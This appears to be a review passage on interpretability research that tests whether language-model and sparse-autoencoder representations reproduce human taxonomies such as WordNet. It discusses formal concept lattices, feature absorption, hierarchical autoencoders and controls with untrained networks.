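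### Abstract domains and larger models

The properties of animals, plants and food are easier to recover than those of events and cognition. Xiong suggests that physical things have perceptible properties, such as shape and habitat, while abstract ones depend on situations and relations that language models encode less directly. The difference is smaller for WordNet's links, where plants score 70.4 and cognition 69.6 with Llama.

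Other explanations are possible. GPT-4o's labels may be less reliable for events and ideas, where it is often unclear whether a property applies. Abstract words may also have more meanings, and a word has the same vector here whichever synset it stands for. The number of synsets could contribute, since directions are harder to estimate from 1,009 events than from 7,342 animals. But it can't explain the whole difference, because food has fewer synsets than cognition and scores about five points higher.

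Xiong also compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better on physical domains and much better on abstract ones. He concludes that they devote more capacity to abstract concepts. But larger models also have longer vectors, which makes it easier for a linear method to separate groups. Repeating the experiment with vectors cut to equal length would be more informative.

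### Who chose the distinctions

GPT-4o, which is separate from the network being studied, supplied the properties and labels when asked for properties relevant to classification. High scores therefore show that a linear calculation can recover these distinctions from the network's vectors, but not that the network would produce the same hierarchy if nobody had asked about these distinctions.

In the five-animal example, no concept matched the carnivorans at a threshold of 0.5. A fitted direction picks them out, because u1 − u2 is above 0.3 only for the dog and the cat. But fitting also works for groups that make no sense. For example, 2·u1 + 2·u3 − u4 is above 1.5 for the dog (1.6) and the sparrow (1.7) and below 1.5 for the other three animals. A suitable direction and threshold exist for each of the 32 possible groups of these animals, so fitted directions could reproduce any taxonomy of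 them, including one based on alphabetical order.

Arbitrary groups would fail a test on new synsets when there are thousands of synsets, because a direction fitted to random labels does not predict the labels of synsets left out of the fitting. Properties that are real but irrelevant to the taxonomy would still pass. For example, if the vectors contain information about spelling, properties like "starts with s" would produce an alphabetical hierarchy from the same network.

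Park and colleagues, whose version of the Linear Representation Hypothesis Xiong uses, reported that categories form polytopes (solids with flat sides) in a language model's space and that directions for nested categories are at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random input, and they challenge the finding in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, where they write that these patterns occur "practically everywhere", even where they should not. Xiong's tests do not rely on right angles, so this objection does not directly refute them. But he reports no comparison with directions fitted to shuffled labels, which would show how much of his result comes from the fitting procedure alone.

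The similarity between directions is weak evidence for the same reason. On a map of the 20 most frequent animal properties, "eat grasses" is close to "eat plants" and "swim in the water" is close to "live in sea". Xiong sees this as a sign that the directions are organised by meaning. However, animals that eat grass also eat plants, so the two directions come from overlapping sets of labels and would tend to be similar anyway.

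The same 20 properties could make the lattice depart from WordNet, because they mostly concern diet, habitat, movement and the time of day when an animal is active. Whales and sharks share several of them, as do bats and owls. A lattice that reproduced GPT-4o's table perfectly would therefore contain many categories that group animals from different branches of the zoological tree. The choice of properties would explain those categories, as well as any agreement with the tree.

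A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the labels only specify which properties to look for. The language models were trained to predict text, not to reproduce GPT-4o's table or a list of WordNet's links. If a direction that separates some flying animals from other animals also works for animals left out of the fitting, the network's training must have led it to place flying animals in similar positions. The inclusion test goes further because it uses the properties to predict links that did not determine the directions. Random directions do not predict these links, and average vectors predict them less well. Any test of whether a network represents certain properties requires someone to specify them, and fitting a direction is a standard way to test for them.

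This reply supports the claim that the vectors contain enough information to reconstruct part of a human hierarchy, but not the stronger conclusion that networks organise their knowledge as that hierarchy, because many other hierarchies may be equally easy to recover from them. Golechha and colleagues want a framework that covers both measurement (how well a direction explains a concept) and intervention (how well it controls the model). Xiong's experiments cover only measurement. His definition of a linear representation requires that moving along a direction changes one property and leaves unrelated ones alone, but he does not test this for the fitted directions. He suggests "logical steering", which would push a vector towards the meet or join of several properties. If this changed the model's output as the lattice predicts, it would be evidence that the network uses the lattice's distinctions.

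### Formal contexts from masked words

In the earlier study *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Steffen Staab built formal contexts from the probabilities that the language model BERT gives to blanked-out words, rather than from its activations. They used three sentence patterns per subject, which reduces the influence of any one wording.

They explain how BERT could learn categories from text that does not define them. The word "raptor" is rare, but sentences about eagles and owls often mention flying and hunting, so a model could learn the category from these shared properties. They prove that counting which objects and attributes occur together recovers the true table, provided that every sentence is a true statement of the form "this object has this attribute". Real text also contains sentences like "penguins cannot fly", which would add to the count for penguins and flying. The proof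 covers only the counting procedure, so it does not show that BERT learns the same table.

The experiments cover official languages of regions, behaviours of animals and symptoms of diseases. With the standard-sized BERT, the method ranked a region's correct language first in about 75 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a baseline that measures the distance between region and language vectors. For animals, the correct answer came first in only 8 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 49 per cent.

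Xiong and Staab then tested whether the probabilities can be used to assign objects to the right formal concepts. The table shows the mean average precision, which is high when members of a category rank above non-members. The ranges cover different models and ways of combining the sentence patterns. The figures for diseases come from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text.

| Subject | Objects × attributes | Cells with a cross | Vector distance | Word probabilities |
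|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.6% | 0.026–0.028 | 0.291–0.701 |
| Animal behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | 0.382–0.395 | 0.382–0.417 |
| Disease symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.8% | 0.256 | 0.377–0.389 |

A random ranking scores roughly the share of objects that belong to the category. For languages, the distance baseline scores almost exactly the share of cells with a cross, so it does no better than chance. The probabilities do far better. For animals, both methods score about 0.4, also close to the share of crosses. F1 scores for animals reach 0.651, but assigning every behaviour to every animal would already score 0.57 on the cells of that table. The method therefore works well for languages and reasonably well for symptoms, but the evidence is weakest for animals, the subject closest to a biological taxonomy.

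The method of combining the patterns can also change the F1 score substantially. For languages, a smaller version of BERT scored 0.249 when Xiong and Staab averaged the probabilities over the patterns and 0.703 when they took the maximum.

Word frequency is another difficulty. A common word such as "dog" may be more likely than "osprey" in almost any sentence about animals, including one about flying. Because a single threshold applies to the whole table, "dog" could get a cross for flying while "osprey" gets none. Frequently mentioned animals would then collect more attributes and move down the lattice because of word frequency rather than zoology. Xiong and Staab found better results for popular diseases than for others, which also suggests that frequency affects the table.

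One concept in Xiong and Staab's lattice for languages groups the regions where German and French are official languages, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. No human hierarchy supplied this category, and the study did not compare its lattices with WordNet. Xiong and Staab therefore describe the method as independent of human-defined concepts. But people wrote the sentence patterns and chose the attributes, and they selected the 25 animal behaviours because these help to tell animals apart.

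They also propose taking the attributes from the model itself. BERT would predict an animal, then something that animal can do, then another animal that can do it, and so on. The lists of animals and behaviours would reflect the model's own associations, although people would still have to write the sentence pattern. The published results use the prepared lists.

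## Sparse autoencoder latents compared with human categories

Xiong's columns came from properties that GPT-4o listed. A sparse autoencoder supplies columns without such a list, because it is trained only to reconstruct activations using few active latents at a time. Zhang and colleagues build formal contexts with inputs as rows and active latents as columns, and only then look for where each human category fits in the lattice.

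### The closure of a human category

The closure of a human category contains every input that activates all the latents its members share. Comparing the closures of several categories puts each category in one of five states:

- **Empty:** no latent is active on all members, so the closure is the set of all inputs.
- **Merged:** another category has the same closure.
- **Parent:** the closure contains the whole of another category.
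- **Child:** the category lies in another category's closure, and its own closure contains no other category.
- **Isolated:** its closure contains no other category, and no other closure contains it.

The label-closed categories are the children and the isolated categories. In the five-animal table at a threshold of 0.5, with carnivorans, bats and birds as the categories, the closure of the carnivorans is {dog, cat, bat}. The carnivorans are therefore a parent, the bats are their child, and the birds are isolated. These states describe the table, so a parent in the table may not be a parent in the taxonomy. Zoologists, for example, do not place bats under carnivorans.

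For ReLU latents, geometry also limits which categories can equal their closure. The convex hull of a set contains its points and everything between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can separate a category from all other inputs exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets don't meet (their proof also covers sets that touch at a boundary). Several latents together require only that the category's hull contain none of the other inputs. A cluster of points with other clusters on every side fails the first condition but can pass the second. A category that forms a ring around another fails both, so no ReLU autoencoder of any width can make it an extent.

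The theorems concern latents that could exist, but training may not find them. In a test with eight separate clusters in a plane, the best single ReLU latent for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405, while the intersection of seven latents had a score of 0.887. For Top-K latents, the score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These are the best results from ten training runs, so they show what is possible but overstate what a typical autoencoder provides.

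### A hierarchy that the labels do not contain

A second synthetic dataset has twelve partly overlapping clusters. Zhang and colleagues pooled all ten training runs and computed the state of every cluster. When about two latents were active per input (L0 near 2), 59 per cent of the clusters were merged for ReLU autoencoders and 76 per cent for Top-K. When L0 was near 64, 75 per cent were label-closed for ReLU and 73 per cent for Top-K. When more latents are active on each point, a cluster's intent contains more latents, and fewer points activate all of them.

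The lattices contained a hierarchy, even though none of the twelve labels is a kind of another. The clusters lie at different distances from the centre. On average, the closure of an inner cluster covered 92 to 95 per cent of its neighbour further out, but the closure of the outer cluster covered only 70 to 73 per cent of the inner one. The outer clusters therefore looked like subtypes of the inner ones.

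The shape of the latents probably explains this. Sparse training tends to make b, the constant in a ReLU latent's score, negative so that the latent is usually off. Suppose b is −1 and the weighted sum equals the distance from the centre in one direction. The latent then activates only for points at a distance greater than 1, so it activates at 1.5 and 3 but not at 0.8. Latents that cover an inner cluster therefore tend to cover the outer one as well, but those that cover the outer cluster often miss the inner one. As with ordinal scaling, a difference in strength becomes a difference in level. If the labels had happened to be nested in the same direction, the result would have counted as agreement in a comparison with a taxonomy.

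The states also predict when people will misname latents. For each cluster, Zhang and colleagues selected the set of latents with the best F1 score, then checked which cluster that set fitted best. For parents, the set fitted a different cluster best in 83 per cent of cases with ReLU and 80 per cent with Top-K, compared with less than 5 per cent for children. The wrong name usually belonged to the cluster most fully inside the parent's closure.

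### First letters in a language model

The test on real activations uses 36 autoencoders from SAEBench, a public benchmark collection, all trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They cover both designs, three widths and six levels of sparsity, with L0 between 18 and 694. The objects are the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, and the categories are their first letters. David Chanin and colleagues designed this task to study sparse autoencoders. It has exact labels, and the categories nest, because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The activations contain the first-letter information, since a linear classifier trained on them correctly names the first letter of 95.8 per cent of new tokens.

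Exact closure preserves every inclusion between categories by definition, but it is of little use here because in 96 per cent of the nested pairs, no latent is active on all tokens of the larger category. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the 70 per cent rule for both coverage and inclusion, so their results hold for pairs of categories but not for chains. The node of a category is the smallest latent that covers it. If no latent covers it, or the smallest one that does is active on more than half of all tokens, the category has no node. They choose nodes on four-fifths of the tokens and report results on the rest.

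With 26 letters and 36 autoencoders, there are 936 nodes to find, one for each letter in each autoencoder. A match requires at least 70 per cent of the node's tokens to start with its letter. Only 5 per cent of nodes match (9 per cent for Top-K and 2 per cent for ReLU), mostly for b, h, f, g and a. In the most common case (55 per cent), the node contains nearly the whole letter and no other complete letter, but is 2.7 times as large as the letter. Such a node is label-closed, so far more letters are label-closed than have a matching latent.

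Which extra tokens a letter's node contains depends partly on the letter's position. The node contains between 25 and 90 per cent of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3 to 27 per cent of those with it in neither first nor second place. Zhang and colleagues summarise the latent's category as "the letter near the start", which is only approximate, since the node for b also contains "getBean" and "listBox", where the b starts a word inside a compound. The tokens that a node misses are mostly foreign, such as Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-". The linear classifier also performs poorly on many of these tokens, so part of the mismatch comes from the language model and would remain with a perfect autoencoder.

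The first control used the latent with the best F1 score as the node, instead of the smallest covering one. This selected the same latent in 63 per cent of cases, and the share of matches remained at 5 per cent. The second control tested whether the node has a simple description other than "starts with b". A language model wrote a rule for it that scored 0.93 on new tokens, but the F1 score on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

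Balanced samples explain the gap. Suppose a rule accepts 95 per cent of a latent's tokens and 7 per cent of all others. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the rule's F1 score is 0.94. But if the latent is active on only 5 per cent of the vocabulary, the same rule applied to the whole vocabulary accepts more wrong tokens than right ones, and its F1 score is 0.58. Naming latents from a balanced sample therefore risks accepting a category much broader than the latent.

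### What happens to nested categories

Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 1,628 categories, including prefixes of two and three letters, tokens with a capital or a leading space, and 16 handwritten lists of words such as weekdays and months. These categories contain 1,614 nested pairs, or 58,104 cases across the 36 autoencoders. If the network's hierarchy followed the human one, the smaller category's node would lie inside the larger category's node. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this happened. In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed.

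| Smaller and larger category | Nested | Same node | Not nested | Larger has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in its letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Random part of the letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Three-letter prefix in two-letter prefix | 0.9 | 39.4 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Word list in its group | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Random part of the group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
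| All pairs, without the random ones | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

Two categories share a node when no latent smaller than the larger category's node covers the smaller category. Their order is preserved, but they can no longer be told apart. This usually happens with a random part of a letter category, which has no latent of its own. Real prefixes share a node less often because many have a smaller latent elsewhere.

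In a Top-K autoencoder with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the node of t contains 10,347 training tokens and the node of w contains 5,138. Tokens that start with "tw" activate both latents, since t is first and w is near the start. The node of w is smaller, so it also becomes the node of "tw", but only 6 per cent of its tokens lie in the node of t. Across all autoencoders, 96 per cent of prefixes lie in the node of their first letter and 44 per cent in the node of their second. A prefix that lies in both has two parents, whereas the spelling tree allows only one.

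The figure of 0.8 per cent is partly a result of reducing each category to a single column. The "tw" tokens do activate the latent for t, so the table contains the inclusion that the taxonomy requires. The method misses it because it represents "tw" by one latent, and no latent is both specific to "tw" and inside the node of t. A lattice with all the intersections could place "tw" below both letters, although intersecting all the covering latents would usually have lost too many of a letter's tokens.

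Categories based on meaning do somewhat better, but not well. The word lists belong to four groups: time, number, place and person. Lists such as the weekdays have their own latents, and different lists share a node in only 1.1 per cent of cases. But the weekday latent usually lies outside the node of "time", and 60 per cent of the lists are not nested in their group, compared with 13 per cent of random parts of the same size. This may be because the lists contain only English words. Many latents are active for a word and its translations, so a latent for weekdays in several languages could extend beyond a "time" latent chosen for its fit to English. Still, 12 per cent of the lists are properly nested, compared with 0.8 per cent of random parts, which is the best evidence in this test for a human hierarchy among single latents.

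The mapping also rarely preserves intersections of human categories. When two categories both have nodes, their intersection maps to the intersection of those nodes in at most 4 per cent of cases. No single latent in any of the autoencoders fits "has a leading space and a capital" with an F1 score above 0.7, but the intersection of the nodes for "has a leading space" and "has a capital" does in 36 per cent of the autoencoders. Round trips return to the starting category for 6 per cent of letters and 0.3 per cent of all categories. Some end at a broader category, but none end at a narrower one.

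### From the latents to human categories

Latents and human categories seem to match better when the comparison starts from the latents. Zhang and colleagues put 269,580 latents from all 36 autoencoders into one order, so a latent and the one above it can come from different autoencoders. For each latent, they found an upper latent, which is the smallest other latent that contains at least 70 per cent of the first one's tokens. For example, the latents for Reuters and CNN both have a latent for news media above them.

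To test whether such pairs are hypernym pairs, they had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 write a rule of up to 20 words for each latent, based on 30 tokens that activated the latent and 30 that did not. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and new tokens, and it picked the tokens that satisfied the rule. A pair passed if the lower latent's tokens satisfied the upper latent's rule and the rest of the upper latent's tokens did not satisfy the lower latent's rule.

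| Upper latent active on | Pairs tested | Hypernym pairs |
|---|---|---|
| under 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% of tokens | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% of tokens | 37 | 3% |

The result for specific upper latents is well above chance, since no pair passed when they replaced the upper latent with another of the same size, but it is based on 28 pairs. Specific upper latents are also uncommon. Of the latents that have an upper latent, 87 per cent have one that is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Even if every other upper latent were specific, only about 12 per cent of all the links would be hypernym links at these rates. A diagram of the whole hierarchy would mostly show narrow latents under a few very broad ones, and the meaningful links would be hard to find.

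Broad latents, like many others, are also hard to describe. In a random sample of latents, the language model found a rule for 79 per cent, but only 26 per cent had a rule that worked on new tokens.

Intersections sometimes have a clearer meaning than the latents that form them. Of the 37 well-described overlaps mentioned earlier, the language model classified 14 as the obvious common meaning of the two latents. For example, a latent for names from the ancient world and another for words meaning "outdated" overlap in words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". The model classified 16 overlaps as capturing only part of what the latents share. It classified the remaining 7, including the verbs of adding and removing, as cases where the two latents have no apparent common meaning until their overlap is examined.

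The tokens that activate one latent of a pair but not the other almost never fit a rule. Only 1 to 4 per cent of these differences had a rule with an F1 score above 0.7, compared with 31 per cent of the overlaps, which are the tokens that activate both latents. This favours a table with only positive columns, since "not active" columns would fill the lattice with such differences. But the rule for an overlap cannot be reliably used to find that overlap again. The rule for one overlap was "farming terms", and the smallest latent that covered all farming terms was active for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

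### Feature absorption

For latents to form a taxonomy, a general latent must be active whenever the more specific latents under it are. Autoencoders often violate this through feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent is active instead.

Suppose an autoencoder has a latent for dogs and another for corgis, and we show it a terrier, a poodle, a corgi and a cat. Without absorption, the dog latent has the extent {terrier, poodle, corgi} and the corgi latent has the extent {corgi}, so corgis lie below dogs. With absorption, the dog latent is inactive for the corgi, which removes one cross from the table. The extents are now {terrier, poodle} and {corgi}, and neither contains the other. No latent is active for all three dogs, so the closure of the set of dogs includes the cat.

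Training for sparsity favours a single latent that combines a general category with a specific one. Suppose the activation vector for a corgi is the sum of a "dog" vector and a "corgi" vector, each of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate latents can reproduce it with a total activation of 2, while one latent that points along the sum needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The single latent therefore has a smaller sparsity penalty in a ReLU autoencoder, and in a Top-K autoencoder it takes up one of the k active latents instead of two.

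Zhang and colleagues use Chanin and colleagues' criterion to detect absorption in the first-letter task. They choose the general latents for each letter by their alignment with that letter's linear classifier. A token counts as absorbed if the classifier identifies its first letter correctly, none of the general latents for that letter is active, and another active latent supplies a substantial part of the letter's direction. In the widest Top-K autoencoders, with about 65,000 latents, 22 to 32 per cent of tokens are absorbed when L0 is 20 to 40. In Top-K autoencoders with an L0 of 160 or more, at most 2.4 per cent are.

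The next table shows how the widest Top-K design changes as L0 increases. For each letter, the general latent is the one most aligned with the classifier. Specific latents are those, other than the general latents, with at least half their tokens in the letter. All figures are averages over the 26 letters.

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent active when a specific one is | 41% | 91% | 99% |
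| Letter's tokens with only a specific latent active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Letters for which the general latent is active on half the tokens or more | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| General latent's precision for its letter | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Letters that are label-closed | 23% | 96% | 27% |

Raising L0 restores the missing crosses but adds unwanted ones. At an L0 of 640, the general latent is almost always active when a specific one is, because it is active for a third of the alphabet. The hierarchy is best at an L0 of 160, yet more than half of the tokens that activate the general latent still start with another letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption, nesting and latents with several meanings are stages of one relation at different levels of sparsity. A claim that a network's categories are flat or nested is therefore incomplete unless it states the autoencoder's L0.

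The synthetic clusters kept becoming more distinct as L0 rose, whereas the letters lost their distinctness again at 640, probably because the methods differ. The closure for a cluster was the intersection of all covering latents, which shrinks when more latents are active. The node for a letter was a single latent, which usually becomes broader.

### Absorption as overlap

On the usual account, the absorbing latent represents a subcategory of the general latent's category, the way corgis are a kind of dog. Zhang and colleagues think the two latents instead represent overlapping categories, neither of which contains the other.

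Their main example comes from the Top-K autoencoder with 4,000 latents. The latent for s misses 682 of the letter's test tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and one latent alone absorbs 306. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of its tokens start with s. The patterns "an s near the start" and "an st anywhere" overlap in tokens such as "stasis", where the autoencoder uses the st latent.

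They found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the autoencoders. None of them lay below the general latent, and 99.99 per cent were neither above nor below it. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent that takes over a general latent's tokens cannot lie mostly inside the set where the general latent is active. In the dog example, the corgi latent is a true child of the dog latent but still ends up beside it. Stronger evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens do not start with the general latent's letter. Most of these latents stand for a word or stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Words meaning "home" overlap with words starting with h, but neither group contains the other, as with fliers and mammals.

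Testing on first letters may favour this account, since spelling and meaning are almost independent ways of classifying words. The human categories of dogs and corgis are nested by meaning, so a latent for corgis would probably include little other than dogs. The test contains no such case, so it doesn't show whether absorption between an animal and its breeds is also an overlap.

The general latent's score is often still positive when it loses its cross. At k = 20, it is positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the affected tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for an average latent. Marking every positive score instead of the top k would restore these crosses, but in an autoencoder with 65,000 latents, even 2 per cent would put about 1,300 crosses in every row. A slightly larger k would not help much, because at k = 80 and above the general latent typically ranks between 500th and 2,900th.

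Absorption also explains only part of the mismatch with human categories. It accounts for 19 per cent of the tokens that a letter's node misses. Of the Indonesian "ber-" verbs that the classifier gets right and the general latents miss, just 1 in 84 is absorbed. For the rest, no other latent takes the general one's place.

### Autoencoders trained for hierarchy

If ordinary training removes the crosses that a hierarchy needs, a different autoencoder design might keep them. Grandien and colleagues compared a standard Top-K autoencoder with five designs that encourage or build in some hierarchy. They trained the autoencoders on image representations from three networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B), mostly with 6,144 latents and always with 64 active at once.

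They require a hierarchy to meet conditions at three levels. Each latent should be interpretable. Within the hierarchy, a child should be more specific than its parent, and siblings should resemble each other. On individual inputs, a parent should be active whenever its child is, and usually at least as strongly. An active parent should often have an active child, and parent and child activations should rise together.

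Only one of the designs has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked a parent to a child when P(parent active | child active), weighted by the child's activation, was at least 0.9. They then removed very small groups, latents with too many children, and links that a longer path already implied. The activation-implication score is the same probability without the weighting, so this construction makes the score high for every design, and it can't be used to rank them. The size and depth of the hierarchies are more informative. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP.

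| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or deeper | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Grouped latents (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 2.7 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 | 11.5% |
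| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – | 6.1% |

Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Once it has used a specific latent, a similar but more general one has little left to explain. It therefore reconstructs the activations best and has no hierarchy under the 0.9 rule. Its activation-implication score was 0.12 under a different rule for linking latents.

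A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct its input at several levels of detail at once. One version uses the first 96 latents, the first 288 and so on, while the other uses the 64 most active latents, the 128 most active and so on. The second version was the only design with a deep hierarchy, and its parents and children were active together more often and more consistently than in the standard design. But the number of levels may overstate the hierarchy's real depth, because about 1,700 latents nearly duplicate a sibling, mostly at the lower levels. The inputs that activate each of these latents overlap with the sibling's inputs with a Jaccard index above 0.5. Children were clearly more specific than their parents only between the first and second levels.

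*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each latent of a top-level autoencoder has its own small autoencoder of child latents, which runs only when the parent's activation is among the k highest. A child can't be active without its parent, which rules out this kind of absorption between them. The design follows Park and colleagues' account of how language models represent hierarchies, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. That account is part of the geometry that Golechha and colleagues dispute.

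Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical sparse autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B. They report that it reconstructs activations better than a standard Top-K autoencoder and is at least as interpretable. In their example, a latent for marriage has children for divorce and engagement. A taxonomy would not place these under marriage, because they belong to the same topic but are not kinds of marriage.

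On images, Grandien and colleagues found no such advantage. The design reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the standard one for all three networks, and its hierarchy made little sense. They measured how specific a latent is by averaging the similarity between the inputs that activate it. A child was almost never more specific than its parent, whereas random pairing would make it more specific half the time. The children often had no recognisable meaning, so the parents were more coherent. In ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, the same test found the child more specific in 94 per cent of links. An autoencoder can thus easily be designed so that the child column always implies the parent column, but this doesn't make the child a kind of the parent.

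All the designs also showed a gradual form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child becomes stronger. This doesn't affect the formal context when the threshold is zero, but at any higher threshold the parent tends to lose its crosses first on the clearest examples of the child. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one without structure, though general latents quickly lost precision as L0 rose in the first-letter results.

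Nested sparsity and built-in links therefore both make parents and children active together more consistently, but only nested sparsity produced links that mostly made sense. Grandien and colleagues did not match the learned categories with ImageNet's or any others, so it is unknown whether either method brings the hierarchy closer to a human taxonomy. Their examples resemble one only in part. In the deeper Matryoshka hierarchy, a latent for birds has various kinds of bird below it, as in zoology, but also angels. The latent for chickens has roosters and hens below it, but also eggs. Another latent groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look little alike in photographs, possibly because CLIP learned from images together with their captions and all three can be called "pool".

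## What a match with a human taxonomy would show

Suppose a study finds that a trained network's lattice contains nearly every class of a zoological tree, correctly nested, and that randomly permuted labels almost never do as well. It would be natural to conclude that the network has learned the taxonomy. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The order in the lattice is a fact about the network, and not something every table would produce.
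- Training produced the order, which would not have come from the inputs or the method alone.
- The taxonomy is a sound standard.
- The network uses these categories to produce its output.

### An order that every table has

Every table of crosses yields a complete lattice, so even a network with random weights has one. Only its shape can be evidence, because some shapes rarely arise by accident. If coin tosses fill two columns, the chance that the first lies entirely inside the second is (3/4)ⁿ for n objects, since each object has a one in four chance of having the first attribute without the second. This is 24 per cent for five animals but 0.3 per cent for 20. A "sparrow" column that lies entirely inside a "bird" column across hundreds of varied pictures is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

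But this reasoning assumes that neither column is very broad. If one unit is active for 99 of 100 pictures and an unrelated unit is active for five, the smaller column has a 95 per cent chance of lying inside the larger one. Nesting can also come from the geometry of the latents, as in the synthetic clusters of Zhang and colleagues, which formed a hierarchy even though their labels had none.

### Hierarchies already in the inputs

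Even a very unlikely shape may not come from training, because pictures and words contain taxonomic information before a network processes them. If most photos of birds show them against the sky, a column for "the top left corner is blue" might contain the sparrow and the eagle and no other animal. A table of raw pixels would then have a category of birds. In text, names often include the category, as in "sugar maple" and "golden eagle", so a program that only compared strings of letters could find many of WordNet's links.

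To find out where the agreement comes from, an analyst can repeat the whole procedure on tables from other sources, with the same objects, threshold rule and measure of agreement.

| Source of the table | What equally good agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels, or the letters of the words | The inputs already contain the hierarchy |
| The same network before training | Random weights preserve enough of the inputs' structure |
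| The trained network, through an autoencoder with a random encoder | The categories that the autoencoder learned add little |
| The network or autoencoder, trained again from another random start | The hierarchy does not depend on a single run |

An untrained network is a demanding control because its activations still carry information about the input. Identical inputs produce identical activations, and similar inputs usually produce similar ones. *SAEBench* (2025), the paper behind the autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues used, reports that linear classifiers could identify human categories from a language model's activations with 94 per cent accuracy when the model was trained and 84 per cent when it was randomly initialised.

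Directions fitted to labels might therefore work fairly well on an untrained model too. Xiong's main results include no comparison with an untrained model, so they don't show how much of the agreement with WordNet required training.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and versions of them with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained word vectors at the input, while others had random word vectors as well. In a further control, they gave the trained model new random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

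For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activates the latent. It then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples activate the latent. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models.

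The random networks' latents were easy to describe because many responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. A latent that responds only to the word "eagle" is easy to describe, but it does not represent a category of birds.

Readable column names are therefore no evidence that training produced the categories. But the result doesn't show that an untrained network would match a taxonomy. If every latent responds to a single word and the objects are words, the lattice is as flat as Endres and Földiák's local code, with no classes above the words. An untrained network could have interpretable latents without having a hierarchy that matches the taxonomy. Heap and colleagues object to treating high average scores as proof that autoencoders capture what trained models have learned, but they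 don't claim that autoencoders miss it.

Several other measures do separate trained networks from random ones:

- In *SAEBench*, autoencoders on the trained version of Pythia-1B clearly outperformed those on the random version on most measures, especially in identifying human categories from a few latents.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of two models, none of the 175 features it looked for reached the required score. In a third, 11 did, which the study attributes to similarities between the input vectors.
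- *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly an autoencoder's latents contribute to covering the activation space. At all ten layers compared, the contributions were more uneven for a trained model than for a random copy. However, this is based on a single pair of models.
- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also finds high description scores for a random network, but its latents do not recur when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

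Training clearly changes what autoencoders find, but none of these measures compares a hierarchy with a human one. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*. For each word, they find its "expert" units, whose activations distinguish sentences about that word from other sentences. They treat two words as similar if the words share many experts. In fully trained Pythia models, this similarity correlated with human judgements at 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.84 between people. After only one training step, the correlation was not significant, so the agreement came from training.

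They also tested for a hierarchy in the 12-billion-parameter model. Of the experts that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" share, 42 per cent are also experts for "animal". Across ten such domains, the figure ranged from 32 to 76 per cent, and it stayed below 15 per cent in two baselines. But a concept lattice requires the opposite inclusion. "Dog" lies below "animal" only if every expert for "animal" is also an expert for "dog", because the more specific concept has the larger intent. Suppose "animal" has 1,000 experts, the four species share 100, and 42 of those 100 are also experts for "animal". The score is 42 per cent, even though each of the other 958 experts for "animal" is missing from at least one species.

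The inputs may also contribute to this result, since sentences about animals often mention dogs and cats. Counting the words the sentences share would show how much.

### Random seeds and random encoders

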